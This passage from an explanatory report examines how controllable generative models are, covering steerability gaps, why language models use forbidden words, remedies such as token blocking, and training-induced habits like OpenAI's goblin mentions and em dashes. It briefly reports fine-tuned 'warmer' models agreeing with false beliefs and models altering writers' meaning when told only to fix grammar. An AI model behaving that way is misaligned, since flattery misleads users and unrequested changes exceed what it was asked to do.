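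A model's reachable set can cover every level of an attribute even if the model doesn't reliably produce the level requested. FLUX-s and SDXL produced images across the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* notes that this was the widest gap between what the models could reach and how well they followed the request. The *GenCtrl* paper summarises saturation as uncontrollable, although these two models met its own definition of controllability.

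They could pass because a value counts as reachable if any sampled input leads to it, including inputs that asked for something else. The same can happen with a persistent trait. If a model put a dash in half of its answers whatever the prompt said, both "present" and "absent" would be reachable, even though forbidding dashes had no effect and suppression was zero. An evaluator who uses the toolkit to study persistence should therefore allow only prohibitions as inputs, and report how often the trait appears as well as whether it ever disappears.

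Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply only to the inputs, detector and openings that the evaluator chose. A test of polite requests in English, for example, guarantees nothing about angry requests in French. The results are also weak evidence about the strongest systems now in use, because the models tested were fairly small. The Decoder notes that none had more than 14 billion parameters.

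### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

When a user can't get the picture they want, the model may be unable to draw it, or the user may not have found a prompt that works. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) separate these two problems mathematically in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*.

Let *r*(*x*) be the value that a user places on an output *x*, and let *x̂* be the output that the user ends up with. Write *r*\*(all) for the value of the best output imaginable and *r*\*(model) for the best output that the model can produce. The user's total loss is *r*\*(all) − *r*(*x̂*). Subtracting and adding *r*\*(model) splits it into two parts:

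*r*\*(all) − *r*(*x̂*) = [*r*\*(all) − *r*\*(model)] + [*r*\*(model) − *r*(*x̂*)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, which no prompt can close. The second is the steerability gap, the part of the loss that a better prompt could have avoided. For example, a user's ideal picture might be worth 10 to them, the best the model can produce 9, and the one they get 4. The producibility gap is then 1 and the steerability gap is 5.

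For the furniture retailer's customer, a model that cannot draw an empty living room without an elephant has a producibility gap. If the model can leave the elephant out but the customer's prompts keep producing one, it has a steerability gap. The split therefore separates a model that cannot leave out a trait from one that can but doesn't follow the instruction.

Researchers usually can't observe how much a user values each possible picture, so Vafa and colleagues gave people a goal. They generated a picture with a model, showed it to a participant, and asked the participant to recreate it by prompting the same model. They scored each attempt as the negative of its distance from the goal picture, as judged by other people. Because the model produced the goal picture, it can produce an output at distance zero, so the producibility gap is zero and any remaining distance is the steerability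 gap.

The study used ten image models, 554 goal images and 277 participants, who had five attempts at each image. Other people rated 60% of the attempts as unsatisfactory. They preferred the fifth attempt to the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate ranged from 51% for SD3-large to 74% for Photon-flash.

Some of this improvement probably came from having several tries. To estimate how much, Vafa and colleagues gave a language model each participant's first prompt and asked it to write variations, without showing it the goal or any of the pictures. They then compared the best picture from these blind rewrites with the participant's best. Blind rewriting achieved 52% of the participants' improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20 attempts. So when people seem to be learning how to steer a model, much of their progress may be luck.

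Poor descriptions were also only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, judges thought a participant's first prompt described the goal picture better than it described the picture the model made from it, so the user had described the goal reasonably well and the model had drawn something else.

A smaller study with five language models gave similar results. Participants saw a news headline and a restyled version of it, and had to get the model to produce the restyled version. Their prompts could not include any words that appeared only in that version. Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results, and the rate of improvement was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

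These figures probably overstate how frustrating everyday use is. Someone who wants a picture of a beach will accept many different beaches, whereas the participants had to match one exactly. The image models also date from 2022 to 2024. The exact-match requirement affects the comparison with blind rewriting less, because both sides had the same goals.

The interface also affected the results. In another experiment, with 500 participants and an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, some participants rewrote their prompts as before, while others chose between variations that the system suggested. The last picture was closer to the goal than the first in 55% of cases with rewriting, and in 74% with suggestions from a system trained to offer useful choices. The image model's weights were the same in both cases. Users who can't remove a trait by typing might therefore still be able to remove it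 with other controls on the same model, and the deployer usually decides which controls to offer.

The benchmark can miss persistent behaviour. A model that could produce only one picture would count as perfectly steerable, because every participant would reproduce the goal. Vafa and colleagues demonstrated a milder version of this problem by limiting the random seeds (the numbers that determine the chance element in a picture) available to one model. With fewer seeds, participants came closer to their goals, but the model could produce a narrower range of pictures.

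The same thing happens with individual traits. If every picture from a model contains an elephant, every goal picture will contain one, and no participant will try to remove it. If 99% of pictures contain one, only about one goal in a hundred will test whether users can avoid it. An evaluator could correct this by using only goal pictures that lack the trait, if the model can produce any.

### Requested and actual changes in text

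A model may do what the user asked and change something else as well. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure both the requested and unrequested changes by asking language models to rewrite texts. They score each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and scale every score from 0 to 1. All four scores come from fixed formulas, so they don't depend on another language model's judgement.

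Each text then becomes a point in a space with four dimensions. If *z*₀ is the original text, *z*\* is the user's goal and *ẑ* is the rewritten text, the steering error is the distance between *z*\* and *ẑ*. Chang and colleagues split this error into a part that lies along the requested change and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = error along the requested change / size of the requested change

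orthogonality = error at right angles to the requested change / size of the actual change

Miscalibration measures how much the model overshoots or undershoots the requested change. Orthogonality measures changes that nobody requested. Both are zero for a perfect rewrite.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.3 for formality, and the user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality. Difficulty rose by 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The text moved by 0.3 in difficulty and 0.4 in formality, a total distance of 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which means most of the change was a side effect.

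In the main test, with 2,048 requests, side effects of roughly this size were typical. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, at 0.718. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were hardly smaller. The prompts told the models not to change anything the request didn't cover, even if the result sounded unnatural.

Texts that are difficult to read are often formal too, and the models tended to increase both together. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.404 when asked to change difficulty and formality in the same direction. The error rose to 0.535 when it was asked to change them in opposite directions, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. A trait may therefore persist because the model has learned to associate it with something else the user asked for.

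When Chang and colleagues took four rewrites from the small Llama-3.1-8B and kept the one with the lowest error, the median error was 0.404, lower than the median for a single rewrite from any model in the study. Doubling the number of rewrites brought only small further gains. In the terms of *GenCtrl*, the goal was often reachable but had a low probability, so a user who made one request would rarely reach it.

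Training directly on the steering error also helped. In a simpler test covering only difficulty and formality, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's mean error from 0.300 to 0.119, but mean orthogonality, a measure of side effects, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. One reason is that before training, the model had returned 13% of texts unchanged, which avoids side effects without doing what the user asked.

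The gap in side effects between requests for matching changes and requests for opposite changes almost disappeared after training, mostly because side effects increased for the easier requests. Mean orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for the easier requests, but fell only from 0.330 to 0.317 for the harder ones.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, a benchmark with goals at three levels of specificity for personality, sentiment and features of language. For personality, a broad goal is to express autonomy, a narrower one is to express it through self-directed choice, and the most specific is to use the term "self-authored". A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the goal, following the original instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them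 is low.

Prompts worked about equally well at all three levels of specificity, with overall scores of around 3. Activation steering, which alters the numbers inside a model while it writes, worked less well for more specific goals. On Gemma-2-9B, the best such method's score fell from 2.94 for the broadest goals to 1.72 for the most specific, and another's fell from 2.76 to 0.07. People using an ordinary chatbot can't use activation steering because it requires access to the inside of the model.

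The most specific goals in Xu and colleagues' examples are to add a word or phrase. For sentiment, one such goal was to use the word "hooray". Unsteered answers scored almost zero on these sentiment goals, and asking for the word or phrase raised the average to between 2.36 and 2.57 out of 4. This compares what this report calls the neutral and request conditions, but leaves out the prohibition. Rana's study of forbidden words showed that success at adding words doesn't establish that a model can leave them out.

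*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* comes closer to measuring suppression, because it measures how far prompts can shift a model from its baseline behaviour as the steering effort increases. However, it tests whether models can adopt different personas, and a model might adopt every persona tested while keeping the same small habit in all of them.

### One trait under different measures

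The table applies the measures to dash use in two invented models. The first puts a dash in every answer, whatever the prompt says. The second, as in the earlier example, puts dashes in 40% of answers to neutral prompts, 95% when the user asks for them and 12% when the user forbids them.

| Measure | A dash in every answer | Dashes in 12% of answers after a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and persistence ratio | 0 points and 1.0 | 28 points and 0.30 |
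| Reachable set (Cheng and colleagues), using only prohibitions as inputs | "Present" only | "Present" and "absent" |
| Steerability gap (Vafa and colleagues) | Dashes add nothing to the gap, because every goal text has one | Dashes add a little to the gap when the goal text has none but the answer does |
| Miscalibration (Chang and colleagues), if dashes were a dimension and the user asked to remove them | 1 in every rewrite | 1 in 12% of rewrites and 0 in the rest, so the median is 0 |
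| Score for expressing the goal (Xu and colleagues), when the goal is to use a dash | Full marks | Close to full marks |

The first model gets a perfect result on two of these measures, although no user can remove a dash. The reachable set and miscalibration reveal the problem, but only if the evaluator uses a detector for dashes. With a detector for formality instead, the model could appear fully controllable.

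The second model has the opposite weakness. Its reachable set contains both values, so it passes that test, but about one in eight users who forbid dashes still gets a dash. A median would not show this either, because most rewrites obey the instruction.

Averaging over many traits can hide a complete failure on one of them. If a model always obeys prohibitions on 99 traits and never obeys the prohibition on the hundredth, its average success rate is 99%, but the rate is zero for a user who objects to the hundredth trait. A claim about that trait therefore needs its own result, measured across many wordings of the prohibition and many conversation openings.

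## Why language models use words they were told to avoid

Programmers often tell language models what to leave out. About 31% of the prompts in *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a collection of prompts that programmers had built into their software, contained at least one negative instruction. Rana's study of forbidden words measured how often one model breaks such an instruction and what happens inside the model when it does.

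### The word's probability before and after the prohibition

Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model with publicly available weights, on 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious one-word answer. The prompts covered idioms ("Don't count your chickens before they ___"), facts ("The chemical symbol for gold is ___"), common sense ("You use scissors to ___ paper"), short creative contexts and surreal sentences. Rana compared each prompt with and without a ban on the obvious answer. With the ban, the model answered each prompt 16 times, for a total of 40,000 answers.

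For a single prompt, the base rate *P*₀ is the probability that the model answers with the word when nothing forbids it. *P*₁ is the same probability after the prohibition, and the suppression is *P*₀ − *P*₁. Rana calculated both probabilities from the model's output probabilities instead of counting answers. The calculation takes the probability of each way of writing the word, such as "Paris" or "PARIS", multiplies it by the probability that the word ends there, so that "Parisian" doesn't count, and adds up the results.

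The more likely the word was to begin with, the more often it survived the ban. Rana summarised the relationship with a logistic curve:

failure rate = *σ*(−2.95 + 2.76 × *P*₀), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The curve gives *σ*(−2.95), or 5%, at *P*₀ = 0; *σ*(−1.57), or 17%, at *P*₀ = 0.5; and *σ*(−0.19), or 45%, at *P*₀ = 1. The table compares the curve with the observed rates.

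| *P*₀ | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word | Curve at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

The curve smooths over a jump in the failure rate, which hardly changes between *P*₀ = 0.4 and 0.8, then doubles in the highest range. The curve also gives a failure rate of 5% at *P*₀ = 0, but a logistic curve can't reach zero, so this figure alone is not evidence that the ban introduces words the model would never have used.

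The curve describes averages over many prompts and predicts the result for any single prompt poorly. Its pseudo-R² is 0.165, where 0 means that *P*₀ does not help predict failures and 1 means perfect prediction. Most of the variation between prompts therefore has other causes. The ban can work for one question and fail for another whose answer is equally obvious.

A similar pattern appears in newer and larger models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, with 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally,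 much as failures in Rana's study increased with *P*₀.

Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models repeated their answers less often, in 61% of cases with 4 billion parameters, 53% with 12 billion and 37% with 27 billion. However, a model that fails on negated questions would not necessarily ignore a clear ban on a word. Few people ask what is not the capital of Spain, so the model may in effect be treating "not" as a typing error.

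### Where the prohibition loses its effect

The ban lowered the probability of very likely words by 0.90 on average in successes and only 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, as Rana acknowledges, because in a failure the word is still the most likely answer, which requires a high *P*₁. Measurements inside the model can show where the two groups begin to differ.

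Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. At each position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer updates. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward component, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

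The logit lens applies this final conversion to earlier layers to estimate what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. In Rana's data, the forbidden word becomes likely only in the late layers, and the difference between failures and successes appears in layers 22 to 27.

Rana then divided the word's final score into the amounts that each component added or subtracted. In these late layers, the feed-forward components raise the forbidden word's score, while attention comes to lower it. For prompts with a high *P*₀, the last layer's feed-forward component added 12.4 to the score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, the contributions in the two groups were nearly identical, so most of the difference in this layer comes from how much the ban reduces the feed-forward contribution.

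To test cause and effect, Rana used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. Rana ran 250 prompts with the ban but replaced the residual stream just before the answer, one layer at a time, with its value from the run without the ban. Up to layer 17 this made almost no difference, because later layers could still get the instruction from elsewhere in the text. On prompts where the model had avoided the forbidden word, replacing the state after layer 26 raised that word's probability by 0.24, so by then the state carried much of the ban's effect.

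In failures, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had apparently made the word more likely. But Rana chose equal numbers of prompts from each range of *P*₀, while 70% of all failures fall in the highest range. In that range the ban usually lowers the word's probability, so the patched sample gives too much weight to cases in which the ban backfired.

Other studies also find that models respond internally to negation, but often not strongly enough. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a ___", with and without the negation, and compared the scores of a right and a wrong answer. The models preferred the right answer for 92% to 97% of the sentences without negation but only 45% to 58% of those with it. Adding the negation still moved the scores in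 the right direction in at least 95% of pairs.

Zhou and colleagues trace the errors to attention in the middle and later layers, which promotes words associated with those in the sentence, as "bird" is with "fly". Disabling it raised accuracy on negated sentences by between 8 and 21 percentage points. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. Rana, by contrast, found that late attention mostly opposed the forbidden word. Both findings may be right, since the models and tasks were different, but it is too early to attribute all such failures to one type of component.

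Yoon and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the correction is too weak. In Gemma 3 12B, they identified a part of the attention mechanism that helps retrieve the original answer. Its attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when the model repeated it. In the cases where the model repeated its answer, they then doubled the changes that negation had caused in a set of feed-forward neurons that promote alternative answers, which stopped the repetition about 41% of the time.

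### Whether naming a word primes the model to use it

A popular explanation is that the ban itself causes the model to use the word. The idea comes from psychology, where people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) states that mentioning a topic in a prompt makes a language model more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt forbids it.

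The first version of Rana's paper attributed 87.5% of failures to priming because the model paid more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "do not". That version did not measure how often the same thing happened when the model obeyed. The current version does, and reports the pattern in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. Since the pattern is slightly more common in successes, it can't explain the failures.

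A better test is whether the ban raised the word's probability (*P*₁ > *P*₀), as it did in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Because there were three times as many successes, that is about 170 failures and 240 successes. The ban therefore failed for about 41% of the prompts where it raised the word's probability, and 22% of the rest. Some association is inevitable, since a higher *P*₁ makes failure more likely by definition.

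In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent its use. In the remaining 33%, the ban had little effect. Backfiring is typical only when *P*₀ is low, where failures are rare. Even then, without a mention condition, something other than naming the word may be the cause.

Yoon and colleagues' negated questions show that this kind of failure can happen even when the prompt never names the word to avoid. "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't contain the word "Madrid", but models still answer with it.

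Some evidence does favour priming. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) recorded the average change in a model's internal state when a prompt included an instruction to leave out a particular word. They intended to add this change during other requests as a substitute for the written instruction, but adding it made the forbidden word more likely. Evidently, much of the change represents the word itself. However, a written instruction can also affect later layers in ways that adding an average change does not.

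Mann and colleagues reported that forbidden words rebounded in most of the nine open models they tested, particularly when text on a related subject followed the ban. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. However, their main results compare the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after the longest stretches of filler text. A word may be more likely just because it appeared recently, so this comparison doesn't show that the ban made the word more likely than if the prompt had never mentioned it.

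Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a simple classifier could detect a forbidden concept in a model's internal state even when the output avoided it. They excluded every response that used the concept, so all the traces they found came from responses that obeyed the ban. A model can therefore obey a ban while representing the forbidden word internally, and it may even need that representation, since it has to process the word to know what to avoid.

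Traces of a forbidden word may affect the text even when the word itself does not appear. Ramnauth and Scassellati report that responses that avoided the word were still closer in meaning to it than responses to prompts that never raised the subject. For example, a model told not to use the word "knife" might describe a kitchen and dwell on chopping boards. A detector for the word would record a success, but a user who wanted to avoid the subject altogether would be dissatisfied.

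### Easier tasks and reasoning models

The party game Taboo is easier than Rana's one-word prompts. Players must describe a target word without using any word on a list of related words, but they can choose any others. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on 194 Italian Taboo cards. With no ban in the prompt, only 34% of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3's descriptions obeyed the rules. The share rose to 91% when the prompt listed the forbidden words and banned both them and words from the same root. This model is smaller than Rana's, so its much lower failure rate is probably due largely to the easier task.

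The other model, GPT-OSS-20B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. With the ban in the prompt, it obeyed the rules in 97.4% of descriptions when it reasoned first and 72.2% when it didn't. People showed a similar difference. They obeyed the strict rules in 82% of their spontaneous descriptions and 97.5% of their carefully written ones, though each figure comes from only about 40 descriptions.

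Reasoning may not account for all of the model's improvement, because Candussio and colleagues applied a repetition penalty only in the reasoning condition. Such a penalty lowers the probability of words that have already appeared. In common implementations this includes words in the prompt, so the penalty may have suppressed the forbidden words directly.

Reasoning can also make compliance worse. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that reasoning helped models follow formatting rules but sometimes led them to focus on content and neglect simple mechanical rules, such as word limits or a ban on capital letters. In other cases, models added explanations or translations that broke the rules.

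Tests of more capable models need careful detectors. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) asked 15 models to write without a particular letter and sorted the failures by type. GPT-5.2 had 493 recorded failures. In 443 of them it had declined the task as infeasible and used the letter in its explanation, and the other 50 were real attempts that broke the rule. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 235 of 288 failures were real attempts, and most of the others restated the rule using the forbidden letter. A program that only searches for the letter would treat all of these as the same failure, and one that searches for a forbidden word can make the same mistake with an answer such as "I have left out the word Paris".

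### Rewording the instruction

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to do instead of what to avoid. If naming a word makes the model more likely to use it, this should help most with words the model was otherwise unlikely to use. It should help less when the question itself makes the word likely, as a question about the capital of France does with "Paris".

Related tasks offer encouraging but indirect evidence that rewording a ban as a positive instruction could help. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studied models that are given an answer and must write reasoning that leads to it. Telling the models not to reveal the answer tied their reasoning more closely to it, while giving them a structure to follow reduced the problem. But such a structure offers much more guidance than a reworded ban. *Compact Constraint Encoding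 for LLM Code Generation* (2026) also suggests that positive instructions are easier to follow in code generation, but it did not test rewording.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest why rewording might work. When their models handled negation correctly, they did so mostly by promoting an alternative, such as "solid" for "not gas", and less by suppressing the negated idea. Rewording "Do not say Paris", which has no obvious opposite, as "describe the city by its river" gives the model an alternative to promote.

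### Blocking the word during or after generation

A more reliable method is to set the forbidden word's probability to zero each time the model chooses the next token. On the Taboo cards, this raised Gemma's compliance to 98.5%, and most of the remaining failures came from giving away the target word. People guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions that models wrote with this blocking, compared with 23% when the models were only told to avoid the words.

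Blocking individual words is difficult because models build many words from fragments. Blocking the first fragment of "catatonic" may also block every other word that begins with the token "cat". One Taboo card banned the Italian phrase "per la miseria". Because "per" and "la" are common words, the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including ordinary prepositions and articles.

The software in *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by waiting until the whole forbidden word or phrase appears. It then goes back to where that word or phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token and continues from there. At full strength, it removed every pattern on lists of up to 8,000 without reducing the quality of the writing, whereas simple token blocking with the longest list cut the quality score from 68 to 28 out of 100. Generation speed fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns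 and 96% with 8,000. Banning a single word would normally reduce speed much less.

A weaker setting allows a forbidden word when nothing else fits. In one example, "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 in an essay about tapestries, and the next candidate, "mural", has 0.0005. The software divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100, but the word is still far more likely than "mural", so it stays in the essay. This setting suits a developer who wants a model to use a word less often, but a user who has banned the word needs the full setting.

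Training can suppress banned patterns permanently without slowing the model down. Paech and colleagues' training method removed 83% to 92% of them from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but only 66% from the larger Llama 3.3. The method works for a fixed list, so it doesn't help when a user forbids a word that isn't on it.

Yoon and colleagues instead trained the model to respond to negation in general, requiring a larger correction when it had been more confident in its original answer. After training, Gemma changed its answer on 97% of negated questions of the kind used in training, up from 58%, and on 85% of other negated questions, up from 47%. Its general ability barely changed. Standard training on example answers produced similar gains, but partly by teaching the model to give the same few replies to everything. These results alone don't show that either method would make the model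 obey "do not use the word Paris".

Steering the model's internal state has given mixed results. Stolfo and colleagues reduced the use of forbidden words by subtracting the internal change associated with an instruction to include the word. On the Taboo cards, a different steering method achieved only 56% compliance when the prompt contained no written ban.

The last option, which Rana recommends for critical uses, is to check the finished answer and try again if it contains the word. How well this works depends on how failures are distributed across prompts. If every prompt had a 44% failure rate, five independent attempts would all fail less than 2% of the time. But a prompt that produces the word 75% of the time would still fail five times in a row in about 24% of cases, and one that always produces it would never pass. Combining this check with token blocking prevents these repeated failures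 for exact words, though neither method stops the model from using a synonym.

Most of these remedies are available only to the developer or deployer. A user in an ordinary chat window can reword a request or ask again, but usually can't block tokens or retrain the model.

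## Writing habits and conventions that instructions do not remove

Some unwanted traits are habits that run through a whole text, such as a favourite metaphor or frequent bullet points, and these are harder to name and find than a forbidden word. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the conversation needs. Users don't ask for these habits and deployers seldom do, so most of them probably come from training.

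### How training produces habits

Developers train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

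Each training stage can add habits. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who write example answers tend to follow the same ideals of correctness, readable layout and good practice. A reward usually scores a whole answer, so it also reinforces anything else that high-scoring answers have in common. If raters prefer well-organised answers, and those answers also tend to contain more dashes, training will produce more dashes.

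In an experiment described in Wu and colleagues' review, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, then compared them with the originals. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes matter, and they agreed with false beliefs more often.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

The frequent mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models are an unusually well-documented habit from training. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar with them, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the investigation. They found that both had become more common, with "gremlin" up 52%, but OpenAI did not consider the level of goblin mentions especially alarming.

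Mentions of creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation pointed to the Nerdy personality. The parts of its system prompt that OpenAI published don't mention creatures. OpenAI then compared answers from the model's reinforcement learning that contained creature words with answers to the same task that didn't.

| Step in OpenAI's explanation | Evidence | How well the evidence supports it |
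|---|---|---|
| Use of the words rose after GPT-5.1 | "Goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% | Shown by comparison |
| The habit was concentrated in the Nerdy personality | 2.5% of responses contained 66.7% of "goblin" mentions | Shown by comparison |
| The Nerdy reward favoured the words | Answers with the words scored higher in 76.2% of datasets | The higher scores are shown by comparison, but their cause is inferred |
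| The habit spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt | During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt | The rise is shown by comparison, but its cause is inferred |
| Fine-tuning on the models' own answers strengthened the habit | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with the words | Inferred |

An answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways too, and OpenAI designed the reward to favour playfulness, so the higher scores may have had little to do with the goblins themselves. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answer again would show whether the word itself raised the score, but OpenAI reports no such test. Either way, the reward would still have reinforced the goblins, because they appeared in the answers that scored higher.

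The spread to other responses is harder to prove. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare the results. OpenAI does not report doing this and says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

The last step is a feedback loop. Training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then fine-tune the model on some of its own answers, which makes it mention them even more. This would explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. However, finding the words in the fine-tuning data doesn't show how much of the increase those examples caused.

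The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A detector that only counted creature words would overstate the problem. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share in which it appears without good reason.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added the prohibition to Codex.

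### The goblin ban in Codex

TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) describes a ban on mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures, unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The ban appears twice in standing instructions of more than 3,500 words.

OpenAI has not published how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins with and without the ban, so its suppression and persistence ratio are unknown. Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex could estimate them, because OpenAI published a command that removes the lines about goblins and leaves the other instructions in place. Running the same coding requests with those lines would give the prohibition condition, and running them without the lines would give the neutral condition. The detector would have to separate relevant mentions from irrelevant ones, since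 code for a fantasy game may need to refer to goblins.

Reports of goblins after the ban don't show that it failed, because the ban was in Codex and the reports come from outside Codex. TidBITS lists eight examples from ChatGPT, but they come from a single conversation in which one mention of goblins refers back to another, so they are not independent. Gizmodo describes a Google employee's chat logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins several times in one day. In both cases the goblins are a default trait. The TidBITS writer later added "don't mention goblins!" to ChatGPT's custom instructions, the standing requests that a user can save, but did not report the result.

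### Em dashes and the habits that replace them

Em dashes became the best-known sign of AI writing, partly because ChatGPT kept using them when users objected. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 14 November 2025 that ChatGPT now obeyed custom instructions not to use them. According to heise online's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI said in its own post only that ChatGPT was better at avoiding them.

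Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured how such instructions affected essays from four models. One version of the prompt gave no instruction about style, another banned Markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold text), and a third banned both Markdown and em dashes. The table shows the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
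|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The middle row is the right baseline for the em dash ban, because both prompts ban Markdown. Against that baseline, GPT-4.1 kept 47% of its dashes and DeepSeek V3 kept 33%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the Markdown ban had already removed almost all of them. Without the middle row, an evaluator would have credited the dash ban with an effect that came mostly from the Markdown ban.

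Freeburg argues that models' habit of using em dashes comes from Markdown in the training text, where dashes often separate parts of a document, and that later training strengthens or weakens it. There is little direct evidence that the habit comes from Markdown. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the fine-tuned version produced none in 9,241. The human essays in the study averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so a high rate alone doesn't show that a model wrote a text.

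Freeburg sent the instructions directly to the models rather than through ChatGPT, so the results don't test Altman's statement about custom instructions. But they show that an OpenAI model could obey the ban by March 2026.

Newer models use fewer em dashes even without being told to. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra used them 88% less often than human writers did before ChatGPT. Other habits remain. Astra described things by what they are not at 12 times the rate of human writers, and Claude made comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" at 82 times the human rate.

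An update to the study covered Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that the model's overall word choice was closer to human writing than its predecessor's, but 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns still appeared at least twice as often as in human articles on the same topics. The researchers gave every model the same prompt and did not ask it to avoid these patterns, so they are default traits. The study did not test whether they persist when a user asks the model to avoid them, and no user could forbid all 2,548 by name. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models as of 1 October 2026.

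Abdulhai and colleagues, whose August 2026 study appears in the same review, found that models changed the meaning of writers' texts even when the prompt restricted them to correcting grammar. A writer would probably notice an out-of-place word such as "goblin" sooner than a slightly altered argument.

### Instructions that contradict training

*Inverse IFEval* tests whether models can abandon conventions that training has taught them. Zhang and colleagues listed the conventions of typical fine-tuning data, reversed them, and wrote 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Some require code without comments or advice without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. Others require deliberately flawed text, wrong answers, or answers based on counterfactual premises. The set also includes faulty questions that the model should correct and instructions that change partway through.

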